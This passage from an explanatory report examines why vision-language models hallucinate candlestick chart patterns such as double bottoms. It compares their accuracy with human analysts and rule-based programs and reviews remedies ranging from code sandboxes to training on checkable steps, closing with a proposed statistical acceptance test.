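0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

If the model has instead learned from commentary in which 80 percent of charts have a double bottom, the same calculation gives a 92 percent probability of a double bottom. The model would be confident and usually wrong, even though it had detected the dips correctly.

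### How the causes could combine

A user might show a model a chart on which the price falls to 100, recovers to 118, dips to 110 and rises again, and ask, "Is this double bottom a good time to buy?" The two lows are 125 pixels apart on the panel described above, so the image has enough resolution to show the difference. But to notice that this is not a double bottom, the model has to locate both lows and compare them, and nothing in the question prompts it to do so.

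The prompt already contains the words "double bottom", and attention heads that copy from the prompt could carry them into the answer. The chart's two dips make the name plausible, and commentary on similar charts would make the model even more likely to use it. Training may also have rewarded definite answers more than objections. Once the name is in the answer, the model can easily produce the usual explanation, because it was trained on many descriptions of double bottoms. It can then add "85 percent" without having measured either low.

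Each step is plausible, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence on price charts. The causes could also work separately. If the user asked only "What do you see?", the model would have no premise to copy, so a false double bottom would have to come from a misreading, an expectation or a habit of guessing.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Antonov attributes about 20 percent of the failure in the cryptocurrency test to the prompt and 80 percent to the architecture, and labels this an opinion. In this view, passing the image to the language model preserves the kind of picture and its general trend but loses exact counts, symmetry and the relations between many small parts, which chart patterns depend on.

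The main argument for blaming the architecture is that models from two companies failed in similar ways, whereas problems with a prompt should affect different models differently. But the companies' models also share much of their training material and many of their training methods, so similar failures do not show that the architecture is the cause. The test could also explain the similarity, because both companies' models took it and most of its charts apparently had no pattern label to match.

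Antonov also points to small image networks that reportedly classify candlestick patterns with more than 90 percent accuracy after training on labelled examples. Some are vision transformers, the type of network that most VLMs use as their encoder. If these can learn the patterns, that type of encoder is not the obstacle, and the difference may lie in the training data.

Lee and colleagues likewise conclude that rewriting text is a fundamental feature of VLM architectures, because even models specialised in transcription often restored the original word when they made an error, though they made fewer errors. When similar-looking letters replaced the originals in scientific papers, word-level accuracy fell by 14.2 points for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B and by only 1.6 points for GLM-OCR, a VLM trained for transcription. The two models differ in both design and training, so the comparison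 can't show which explains the gap, but GLM-OCR's result shows that a VLM need not rewrite much.

Wang's trained control models recovered most of the edited signals, which shows that a VLM can learn to use small details in a candlestick chart. This would be strong evidence against a fixed limit if the control models shared a design with the models that failed. Wang calls them VLMs and describes one as fully fine-tuned, but does not name the model they started from, so the result does not show that Qwen2.5-VL or GPT-5.3 could do as well with the same training. The edits also affected only the last few candles, while a double bottom requires comparing two lows that may be weeks apart.

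Photographs provide a clearer before-and-after comparison. Khayatan and colleagues trained the language model within LLaVA-1.5 to prefer answers that matched the image. LLaVA-1.5 then rejected 85 percent of false premises, up from 6 percent, with its architecture essentially unchanged. Some of the gain came from saying more readily that things were absent, since its recognition of objects that were present fell from 95 to 84 percent. Even so, the original failure came mostly from training.

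Training is therefore a more likely cause of invented patterns than a fixed architectural limit, though image resolution could still make borderline cases hard to judge. To test this directly, researchers could take one of the open models that failed on Wang's charts and train two copies on labelled charts with and without double bottoms, freezing the vision encoder in one copy and letting it change in the other. If the copy with the frozen encoder learned the pattern, the encoder must already have been passing the necessary detail to the language model.

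## How people and purpose-built programs read the same charts

A model that misreads four in ten price charts could be as accurate as an experienced analyst, or far less accurate than a short program that applies a rule to the prices. No published study appears to have compared how models, analysts and programs name the patterns on the same charts. The comparison therefore rests on separate experiments, and all the experiments with people are more than a decade old.

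### People and random prices

In 1959 Harry Roberts of the University of Chicago published a paper on stock-market "patterns" that is now part of charting lore. According to the investment blog The Investment Scientist, which heard the story from the writer Larry Swedroe, Roberts had a computer generate random price changes of about 2 percent a week, started every chart at $40, and asked leading technical analysts whether to buy or sell. The story is second-hand, so it is more useful as an illustration than as data. An analyst who found a head-and-shoulders on one of these charts may have read it correctly, since Lo and colleagues' program also found the shape in random prices.

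*Can Analysts Distinguish between Real and Randomly Generated Stock Prices?* (Arditti and McCollough, 1978) describes a more formal test. The researchers charted the prices of five well-known shares, each alongside two random series, and asked investment analysts to pick the real one without telling them the company or the period. The analysts showed no consistent ability to do so.

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, got the opposite result with an online game. Players watched two moving price charts. One replayed real returns from a market such as gold or the Nasdaq Composite index, and the other showed the same returns in shuffled order. Shuffling kept the average and spread of the returns but destroyed any pattern over time. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real and learned at once whether they were right.

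In eight contests, 78 players made 8,015 guesses about which chart was real. Players who worked in finance were right 73.6 percent of the time and the others 72.2 percent. In each contest, pure guessing would have matched the players' score at most about once in 200 times. The margin over chance was sometimes small. In one contest, 26 players picked the real chart in 506 of 910 guesses, or 56 percent.

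The players may not have used chart patterns. One wrote that the real chart was smoother in two of the contests and noisier in two others, and that people could often pick it out by eye in under a second. A player who had learned this could win without finding any peaks or troughs. Models can take a similar shortcut by answering from a chart's slope.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues think immediate feedback explains most of the players' success. This is plausible and could account for the difference from the 1978 result, but they did not test a group without feedback. The VLMs in the tests described so far were not told after each chart whether they were right, so the 1978 analysts are probably the closer comparison.

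### When analysts disagree

No published study appears to have measured how often analysts agree that a particular chart contains a head-and-shoulders or a double bottom. The definitions in Osler's eight manuals agreed, but people can still apply a shared definition differently to an untidy chart. One practitioner's impression, published on the trading blog TraderFeed (2017), is that two technicians can easily reach radically different conclusions from the same chart because they look back over different periods or define the pattern differently.

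Disagreement between analysts limits how well any model can score. If two equally good analysts judge whether each of 100 charts contains a double bottom and agree on 70, a third analyst of the same quality would match either of them on about 70. A model that scores 70 percent against one analyst's answers therefore does as well as a professional.

Even a perfect reader would fall short of 100 percent, because the analysts' labels contain mistakes. If each analyst is right with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

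agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate analysts make independent errors on a yes-or-no label and agree on 70 percent of the charts, each is right on about 82 percent. A perfect reader would therefore match either analyst on only about 82 percent of the charts. Taking the majority view of three such analysts removes about half of the label errors.

| Two analysts agree on | Perfect reader's score against one analyst | Against the majority of three |
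|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

In practice, analysts probably misread the same borderline charts, which would make them agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. A perfect reader would then score lower than the table suggests. A model trained on one analyst's labels could score higher by copying that analyst's habits, including the mistakes.

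High agreement can also mean little when patterns are rare. Two analysts who each answered "yes" to 10 charts in 100 at random would still agree on about 82, mostly because both answered "no". A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, two sets of labels for one question matched on 94.4 percent of 1,293 records. But nearly all the labels were "coherent", so chance alone would have produced about 89 percent agreement, and kappa was only 0.48. These labels did not concern chart patterns, but the same problem would arise in a collection of charts where few contain a double bottom.

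Some benchmarks avoid the disagreement by using fixed rules to produce the reference answers. *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about financial charts, computes its reference evidence from prices and volumes and uses finance professionals only to check the automatic scoring. This makes the answers consistent, but analysts may still disagree with them. In a pilot, the scoring measure that best tracked people's overall judgements of reliability correlated with them at only 0.47.

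### Where the 90 percent figures come from

Accuracies above 90 percent, like those Antonov cites for small image networks, are real, but they come from easier or different tasks.

*Encoding Candlesticks as Images for Pattern Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen and Tsai, 2019) reports 90.7 percent accuracy on euro–dollar prices for a network that learned eight patterns of up to three candles each, such as the "hammer" and the "morning star". The network's input was a set of small matrices computed from the prices of ten one-minute candles, not a drawn chart. The labels came from a textbook's rules, which Chen and Tsai loosened because the strict versions matched too few examples.

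The test set had 350 windows for each pattern and only 350 with no pattern. The network reported a pattern in 83 of the windows that had none, or 24 percent. These errors are hallucinated patterns. Chen and Tsai think they do little harm, but if only 50 windows in 1,000 contained a real pattern, roughly five in six of the patterns the network reported would be false.

The same design did slightly better, at 92.4 percent, when Chen and Tsai trained and tested it on simulated random prices, in which no pattern can predict anything.

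In *Stock Chart Pattern recognition with Deep Learning*, Velay and Daniel (2018) studied a larger shape, the bearish flag, which is a sharp fall, a slow rise and then another fall of similar length. They used a hand-written detector to label half-hour stretches of Alphabet's share price, then trained several networks to reproduce the labels. A network given the prices as numbers found 97 percent of the flags, while one given candlestick images found 73 percent. Another network given the numbers found only 64 percent, so the image format was not the only difficulty.

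Velay and Daniel picked their validation examples at random from the same share and period as the training examples. When they tested on another company's shares, the results were very poor, even though the pattern was the same and they had rescaled the prices. A trained classifier can therefore do well on new examples from a familiar source and fail elsewhere. Some of the best network's apparent false alarms were real flags that the detector had missed, so labels made by a program can also be wrong.

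The highest figure, 99.3 percent, comes from Mersal et al. (2025), *Enhancing market trend prediction using convolutional neural networks on Japanese candlestick patterns*. Their network sorted images of euro–dollar charts into bullish and bearish. Although the title refers to prediction, the labels came from a software library's rules for 61 patterns and from a moving average, not from later prices. Neighbouring images also shared half their candles, which makes the test easier if one is in the training set and the other in the test set.

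The referees noticed the problem with the labels. In PeerJ's published *Review History*, one calls the high accuracy unsurprising because explicit rules produced the labels. In a comment on the accepted version, a referee still questions whether the network detects more than the moving average. By then the paper had gained a trading simulation with a net profit of 22.5 percent, but no comparison with simply trading on moving averages.

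A network trained on labels that a rule generated learns that rule. Its success shows that the input contains enough information to identify the shape, but not that the shape predicts prices.

*Learning Predictive Candlestick Patterns*, a Stanford student project, used charts that each showed two and a half hours of trading. It labeled each chart "up", "down" or "flat" according to the price 25 minutes later. The project grouped the charts by appearance, and in the ten best groups 87 to 91 percent of the charts were flat, compared with about 80 percent of all the charts. The method was right on 86 percent of the flat charts but only 47 percent of the rises and 42 percent of the falls. Its overall accuracy was about 78 percent, slightly worse than always answering "flat".

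*Investigating Market Strength Prediction with CNNs on Candlestick Chart Images* (2025) compared a network's predictions from charts with and without detected candlestick patterns. Adding the patterns did not improve the predictions. This is only weak evidence that the patterns are useless, because the plain charts already contained the same candles and the network might have been using them.

### Rules applied directly to prices

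A program that receives the prices does not need to interpret an image or learn from examples. *Head and shoulders*, a study of 1973–1994 exchange rates, used such a program, based on the criteria in charting manuals.

Wang tested simple purpose-built programs on the edited candlestick charts. A set of charting rules separated bullish from bearish signals with an AUC of 0.964, and a machine-learning program given standard technical indicators reached 0.994. The seven VLMs had all scored close to 0.5.

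The programs had large advantages because they worked from numbers and the charting rules resembled those that defined the right answers. The machine-learning program was also meant to check whether the charts were solvable, so it may have used traces of the editing. Even the charting rules labeled only 42 percent of the charts correctly, compared with 27 percent for random labels. They ranked the signals well but were much worse at setting the cutoffs between categories.

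### Errors that models share with people

People also see trends in noise. Hasanhodzic and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Kroll, Levy and Rapoport in which 40 people chose between two assets with random returns. The participants knew the returns were random and could check this, but many still kept coming up with theories about trends that did not exist. In experiments from 1993, De Bondt found that people tend to see trends in past prices and expect them to continue.

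The VLMs in Wang's test made a similar error when they tended to predict that the past direction would continue on charts with unpredictable outcomes. So did GPT-4o when it ranked shares by their recent gains. The error is more understandable in the models than in the people in the 1988 experiment, because the models weren't told that the outcomes were random. The studies also measured different things, so they can't show whether models extrapolate more than people do.

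People and models may differ most clearly in how they respond to small changes in a chart. Wang's three open models usually gave exactly the same probability for both charts in an edited pair. A chartist who believed in breakouts would presumably change their answer if the last candle fell back into the trading range. But Wang did not test people, and a person who saw the two charts an hour apart might also give the same probability for both.

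Purpose-built classifiers have their own failures, such as the collapse in performance on another company's shares. Asking where the double bottom is in a chart that has none can mislead both people and VLMs, but not a classifier, because it takes no questions.

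## What reduces the errors

Some remedies change the model's input, some change the answers it may give, and others retrain it. Most published trials used general charts, photographs or text. The main exception is an October 2026 trial in which a small model learned to inspect candlestick charts by writing code, and its score more than doubled. No trial appears to have measured whether a remedy stops a model from reporting a double bottom or a head-and-shoulders that isn't there.

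### Numbers instead of a picture

A model that receives prices as text does not have to estimate them from pixels. Two of the three models answered Mercor's rising-wedge question correctly only when they received the prices as text.

*Format Matters* (2025) gave 12 models the same data as a chart or as a table and scored how well they judged claims about it. Eleven did better with the table. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, scored 73.6 out of 100 with the table and 59.0 with the chart. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 83.3 with the table and 87.0 with the chart.

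With long series, the advantage of numbers over plots can reverse. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), four models answered questions about heartbeat recordings, and all did better with a plot than with the numbers, probably because the numbers took up so much text. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-27B, which got 49.7 percent correct with the plot and 42.1 percent with the numbers. *KairosVL* (2026) reports a similar result for commercial models, which tended to copy long stretches of data into their reasoning. Even a few hours of readings taken every half minute caused problems. Three hours at that rate is 360 readings, while half a year of daily candles has about 500 prices. Pasting a whole price history into a chatbot could therefore make its answers worse.

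An easier option is to print the important values on the chart. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), models that wrote captions for time series gave more accurate maximum, minimum and average values when the plot had numbers printed on it. For a double bottom, the useful numbers would be the two lows, which someone has to find first.

Numbers also don't stop a model from extrapolating, as GPT-4o's share rankings from a table of returns showed.

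### Converting the chart to a table

A user who has only a screenshot of a chart can try to recover the numbers from it. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey, calls this chart-to-table translation. DePlot (2023), an influential early system, used one model to turn a plot into a table and a separate language model to answer questions about it. A user can check the table against the chart, but the second model can't recover a value that the first misread.

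A current vision-language model can write out a chart's data as a table and answer the question in one response, but without training this can lower its accuracy. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, prompted Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the chart type, write out the data, reason step by step and then answer. Its accuracy on ChartQA fell to 73.1 percent, from 82.0 percent when it was asked the question directly. On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, it fell from 48.7 to 29.6 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a small model, and a larger one might lose less accuracy.

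Price charts need more precise tables than most chart benchmarks require. The usual scoring accepts a number within 5 percent of the true value. If a chart has lows at 100 and 108 and a model reads both as 104, both readings would count as correct, but the table would show a double bottom that isn't in the chart.

### Letting the model run code or zoom in

Zhang and colleagues, whose candlestick benchmark showed that current models do badly on dates and multi-step questions, also tested a remedy. They let Qwen3.5-9B write code to crop the chart, match price bars to dates and do calculations. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the model used each result or error message to decide what to do next. To check for a double bottom this way, a model could crop the area around each low, measure its height in pixels, convert the heights to prices using the axis, and compare the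 two prices.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage of responses in which GPT-5.6 found an invented or contradicted supporting claim.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Correct | Responses with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.6 | 76.7 |
| Sandbox, no extra training | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Sandbox, after training | 53.2 | 4.1 |

Before training, the model did slightly worse with the sandbox than without it, and 10.3 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Training began with more than 50,000 worked examples, followed by practice in which the model was rewarded mainly for correct answers and working code. After training, 87.2 percent of its attempts succeeded.

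Training on the same financial questions without code helped much less. The model scored 29.2 percent when trained only on final answers and 34.6 percent when also trained on written reasoning. The comparison is not quite equal, because the version trained on code had additional practice examples. Before the final stage of training, that version scored 49.1 percent when its examples included errors followed by corrections, and 44.3 percent when they showed only successful attempts.

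The gains mostly carried over to question types that were not in the training data. The trained model answered 50.5 percent of those correctly, compared with 55.3 percent of the familiar types. It also improved on the basic questions, from 58.3 to 97.7 percent. But it answered only 10 of the 70 multi-step questions correctly, and about one in five of its correct answers lacked full support from the chart. Zhang and colleagues did not give the sandbox to the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.1 percent from the image alone and might do much better with code.

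The evidence for zooming is weaker. Seven existing models designed to crop, mark up or otherwise work with images scored between 1.2 and 18.3 percent on the same benchmark. Without results for the same models with those tools turned off, we cannot tell whether the tools helped. A sharper image can help by itself. When *TimeSeriesExamAgent* raised the resolution of the heartbeat plots from 25 to 100 dots per inch, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 31.0 to 44.2 percent.

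### Leaving the verdict to a program

If the prices are available, a program can decide whether the chart has a pattern, and the VLM only has to describe the result. The program would apply a rule such as Lo and colleagues' and give the VLM either "double bottom, lows of 100 and 102, 25 trading days apart" or "no listed pattern". Other software could then reject any description that names a pattern the program didn't find.

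No published trial appears to have tested this division of labour on chart patterns. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who, while collecting training examples, compared a model that wrote all its own code with one that could also call ready-made, human-checked tools for tasks such as reading values and aligning dates. The tools raised the share of 690 questions that produced a usable solution from 55.5 to 74.8 percent, and from 33.9 to 64.8 percent on the hard questions. In both cases a teacher model that knew the answers gave feedback, and the researchers call the comparison a simulation, so these figures are not estimates of accuracy in ordinary use.

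This approach would prevent most hallucinated patterns, but the program would miss patterns that its rule excludes, such as a double bottom that spans half a year. The VLM could also add an unsupported forecast to a correct description. If the user has only a screenshot, the program needs a table extracted from the image, which brings back the reading errors.

### Permission to find nothing

The easiest remedy to try is telling a model that it may decline to answer. Wang, Cui and colleagues tested this only on unanswerable chart questions, so their experiment could not show whether it worsens performance on answerable ones.

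In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that encouraged LLaVA-1.6, an older 7B model, to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. They used general images instead of price charts. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions the model got right and the percentage of unanswerable ones it correctly declined, without and with the instruction.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Answerable, without | Answerable, with | Unanswerable, without | Unanswerable, with |
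|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered question or image (UNK-VQA) | 37.5 | 6.1 | 33.2 | 93.8 |
| Correct option removed | 81.1 | 75.7 | 32.3 | 56.1 |
| Options don't fit the question | 78.8 | 73.8 | 65.3 | 87.2 |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 76.3 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 97.1 |

With the instruction, the model declined almost every question in UNK-VQA, which made it nearly useless there. The instruction did less harm on the other three sets, which come from a benchmark that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. A question about a double bottom that isn't in the chart is most like the questions in the last row. On those, the model handled both questions in a pair correctly 53.4 percent of the time without the instruction and 52.3 percent with it, so the extra refusals did not improve its overall performance.

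The researchers also changed the model's internal activity, strengthening features that were more active when it declined and weakening those that were more active when it answered. This raised the last row's pair score to 57.6 percent. On UNK-VQA, the model declined 50.3 percent of the unanswerable questions and got 31.5 percent of the answerable ones right. The instruction did better than this method on pairs where the correct option was missing or the options didn't fit.

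A model can refuse more unanswerable questions without losing much accuracy on answerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested this with text questions rather than charts. Added guidance raised one 8B reasoning model's rate of correct refusals from 16.9 to 43.3 percent, while its accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 61.9 percent.

Allowing a model to report no pattern may have too little effect. Antonov's prompt let the models return an empty list, yet Gemini named a pattern for at least 30 of the 40 past trades. More specific instructions can help with other errors. One such prompt reduced GPT-4o's extrapolation by about 30 percent.

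### Training on checkable steps

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026), this kind of prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in checking claims against charts from 66.0 to 45.7 percent, but raised InternVL3-8B's from 56.2 to 59.9 percent.

Sinha and colleagues instead trained a model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on steps that software can check. The model wrote several responses to each question, and each response earned points for the right chart type, correct entries in the data table, reasoning similar to a reference solution, a suitable format and length, and the right answer. Training then raised the probability of responses that scored above the average for their question. The table compares the trained model's percentage of correct answers with the results of three alternatives: asking the question directly, the step-by-step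 prompt described earlier, and fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions.

| Charts | Direct question | Prompted steps | Fine-tuning | Rewarded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 82.0 | 73.1 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| PlotQA | 80.5 | 52.7 | 74.2 | 78.7 |
| ChartFC | 74.4 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| EvoChart | 48.7 | 29.6 | 46.1 | 53.4 |
| ChartQAPro | 25.7 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 28.4 |
| ChartBench | 66.0 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 68.3 |

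The last three rows are the better test because the training data did not come from those collections. The paper reports gains of 7.3, 4.8 and 3.7 points on them over the fine-tuned model. Compared with simply asking the original model, the gains were 4.6, 2.7 and 2.3 points. On PlotQA, training lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

Training made the numbers cited in the model's written reasoning more trustworthy. On EvoChart, 31 percent of them matched no value in the chart's data before training, compared with 18 percent after. But a number counted as a match if it was within 5 percent of any value in the data. On a price chart with 125 candles between 90 and 130, almost any number in that range would count, including the price of the wrong trough.

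The data tables did not generally improve, although training rewarded accurate ones. The error measure runs from 0 for a perfect table to 2 for one with every heading and entry wrong. On EvoChart, it rose from 0.99 with prompting to 1.22 after training, and it also rose on three of the other four collections measured. Entries had to match exactly, so small differences counted as much as large ones. Even so, a table with errors this common could not be relied on to check whether two lows are within 1.5 percent of their average.

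In *On-Policy Visual Evidence Distillation*, Wei, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find and use visual evidence more carefully. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a stronger teacher gives to each word. The student made several attempts at a question, cropping or otherwise processing the image as needed. Another model compared the attempts and identified the first step that went wrong: finding the relevant part of the image, reading it, or turning the reading into an answer. In one pie chart example, two attempts gave the same wrong answer, one because it misread the order of the slices and the other because it misapplied the rule for the median. The teacher received this diagnosis, and training put extra weight on the words where it changed the teacher's assessment most.

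The method helped one model much more than the other on ChartQAPro, the only one of the 11 benchmarks devoted to charts. InternVL3.5-4B's score rose from 26.0 to 32.3 percent, although ordinary distillation alone raised it to 30.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose only from 20.8 to 21.8 percent. Both models scored higher than their original versions on all 11 benchmarks.

None of this training used named price patterns. Training can also create new errors on candlestick charts. Wang's control model, for example, learned to predict that trends would reverse.

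### Giving the image more influence

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce hallucinations without retraining the model. The method traces each word of an answer back through the network to estimate how much the image and the text contributed to it. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal values to increase the image's share, and discards the adjustment before the next word.

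On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The gain was much smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 85.3 to 86.4 percent. When LLaVA described photographs, the method cut the share of its sentences that mentioned an absent object from 52 to 42.7 percent, but LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 72 percent instead of 75.2 percent.

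Both models also improved on HallusionBench, which includes some charts, but there is no separate score for those. The method could help when a leading question suggests a double bottom. It is less likely to help when the model attended to the chart but measured the lows badly. It also requires access to the network's internal values, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

### A small acceptance test

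Anyone choosing between these remedies needs a test of the actual task. The small test proposed below for double bottoms combines the designs described so far. It is not an established benchmark, and no model has a published score on it.

The test defines a double bottom as two lows in the closing prices that meet Lo and colleagues' tolerance and minimum spacing. The prompt states this definition before asking, "Does this chart contain a double bottom?" so that an answer can't count as correct under some other definition.

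A program then simulates random price series and applies the rule to each. The tester keeps 97 series with a double bottom and 97 with no qualifying pattern, and sets aside near misses and scores them separately. If the charts with patterns came from real price histories, a model might pass by telling real prices from random ones, as the players did in Hasanhodzic and colleagues' game. Simulating both groups avoids this and also rules out any memory of the company.

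The tester then makes matched pairs by copying each of the 97 charts with a double bottom and moving one trough out of tolerance without changing the overall slope. The program checks that no other pair of lows in the edited chart qualifies as a double bottom. A model passes a pair only if it answers "yes" to the original and "no" to the edited version. Random guessing passes a quarter of the pairs.

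The last part uses vertically mirrored charts, on which every double bottom must become a double top. The tester makes each one by dividing a constant by each price. With a constant of 12,000, lows of 100 and 102 become highs of 120 and about 117.6. The ratio between the two prices stays the same, so the 1.5 percent rule gives the same result. Subtracting each price from a constant could change that result. The program should still check each chart, because smoothing can shift the turning points. The tester asks about a double bottom and a double top in separate conversations, and the right answers are "no" for the double bottom and "yes" for the double top. A model that favours bullish names will do badly on this part.

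The 194 original charts are enough to distinguish a model that is right 60 percent of the time from one that guesses. The usual formula for the number of charts is:

n = [ 1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.5, and p₁ is the accuracy to detect, 0.6. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of mistaking a guesser for a better or worse reader, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that is right 60 percent of the time. The two terms in the brackets are 0.980 and 0.412. The square of their sum is about 1.94, and dividing by 0.01 gives 194. A model has to get at least 111 of the 194 charts right to do convincingly better than guessing.

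The edited and mirrored copies don't count towards the 194 because they are not independent of the originals. An accuracy of 60 percent is a low standard for a tool that people might trade on. Distinguishing 95 percent accuracy from 90 percent takes about 240 charts.

### False alarms and misses

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. In this invented example, two models have the same accuracy on a test where half the charts contain a double bottom. The last column shows what would happen if only 10 in 100 charts contained one.

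| Model | Real patterns found | False alarms on patternless charts | Accuracy on the test | Reported patterns that are false in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 75% | 81% |
| B | 55% | 5% | 75% | 45% |

In 100 charts, Model A would report 9.5 real patterns and 40.5 false ones on average, while Model B would report 5.5 real and 4.5 false. A trader who acts on every reported pattern would be much better off with Model B, but someone who checks each one by hand and mainly wants to avoid missing real ones might prefer Model A. The tester should therefore report the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately, so that users can weigh them according to their needs.

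Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely also takes more charts than measuring the overall score. If a model gives 10 false alarms on the 97 patternless charts, the 95 percent interval for its true rate runs from about 6 to 18 percent. If the model also finds 80 percent of the real patterns, and 10 charts in 100 contain one, anywhere from 39 to 67 percent of the patterns it reports could be false. With 100 false alarms on 1,000 patternless charts, the interval for the false-alarm rate would narrow to about 8 to 12 percent. A program can generate the extra charts at almost no cost.
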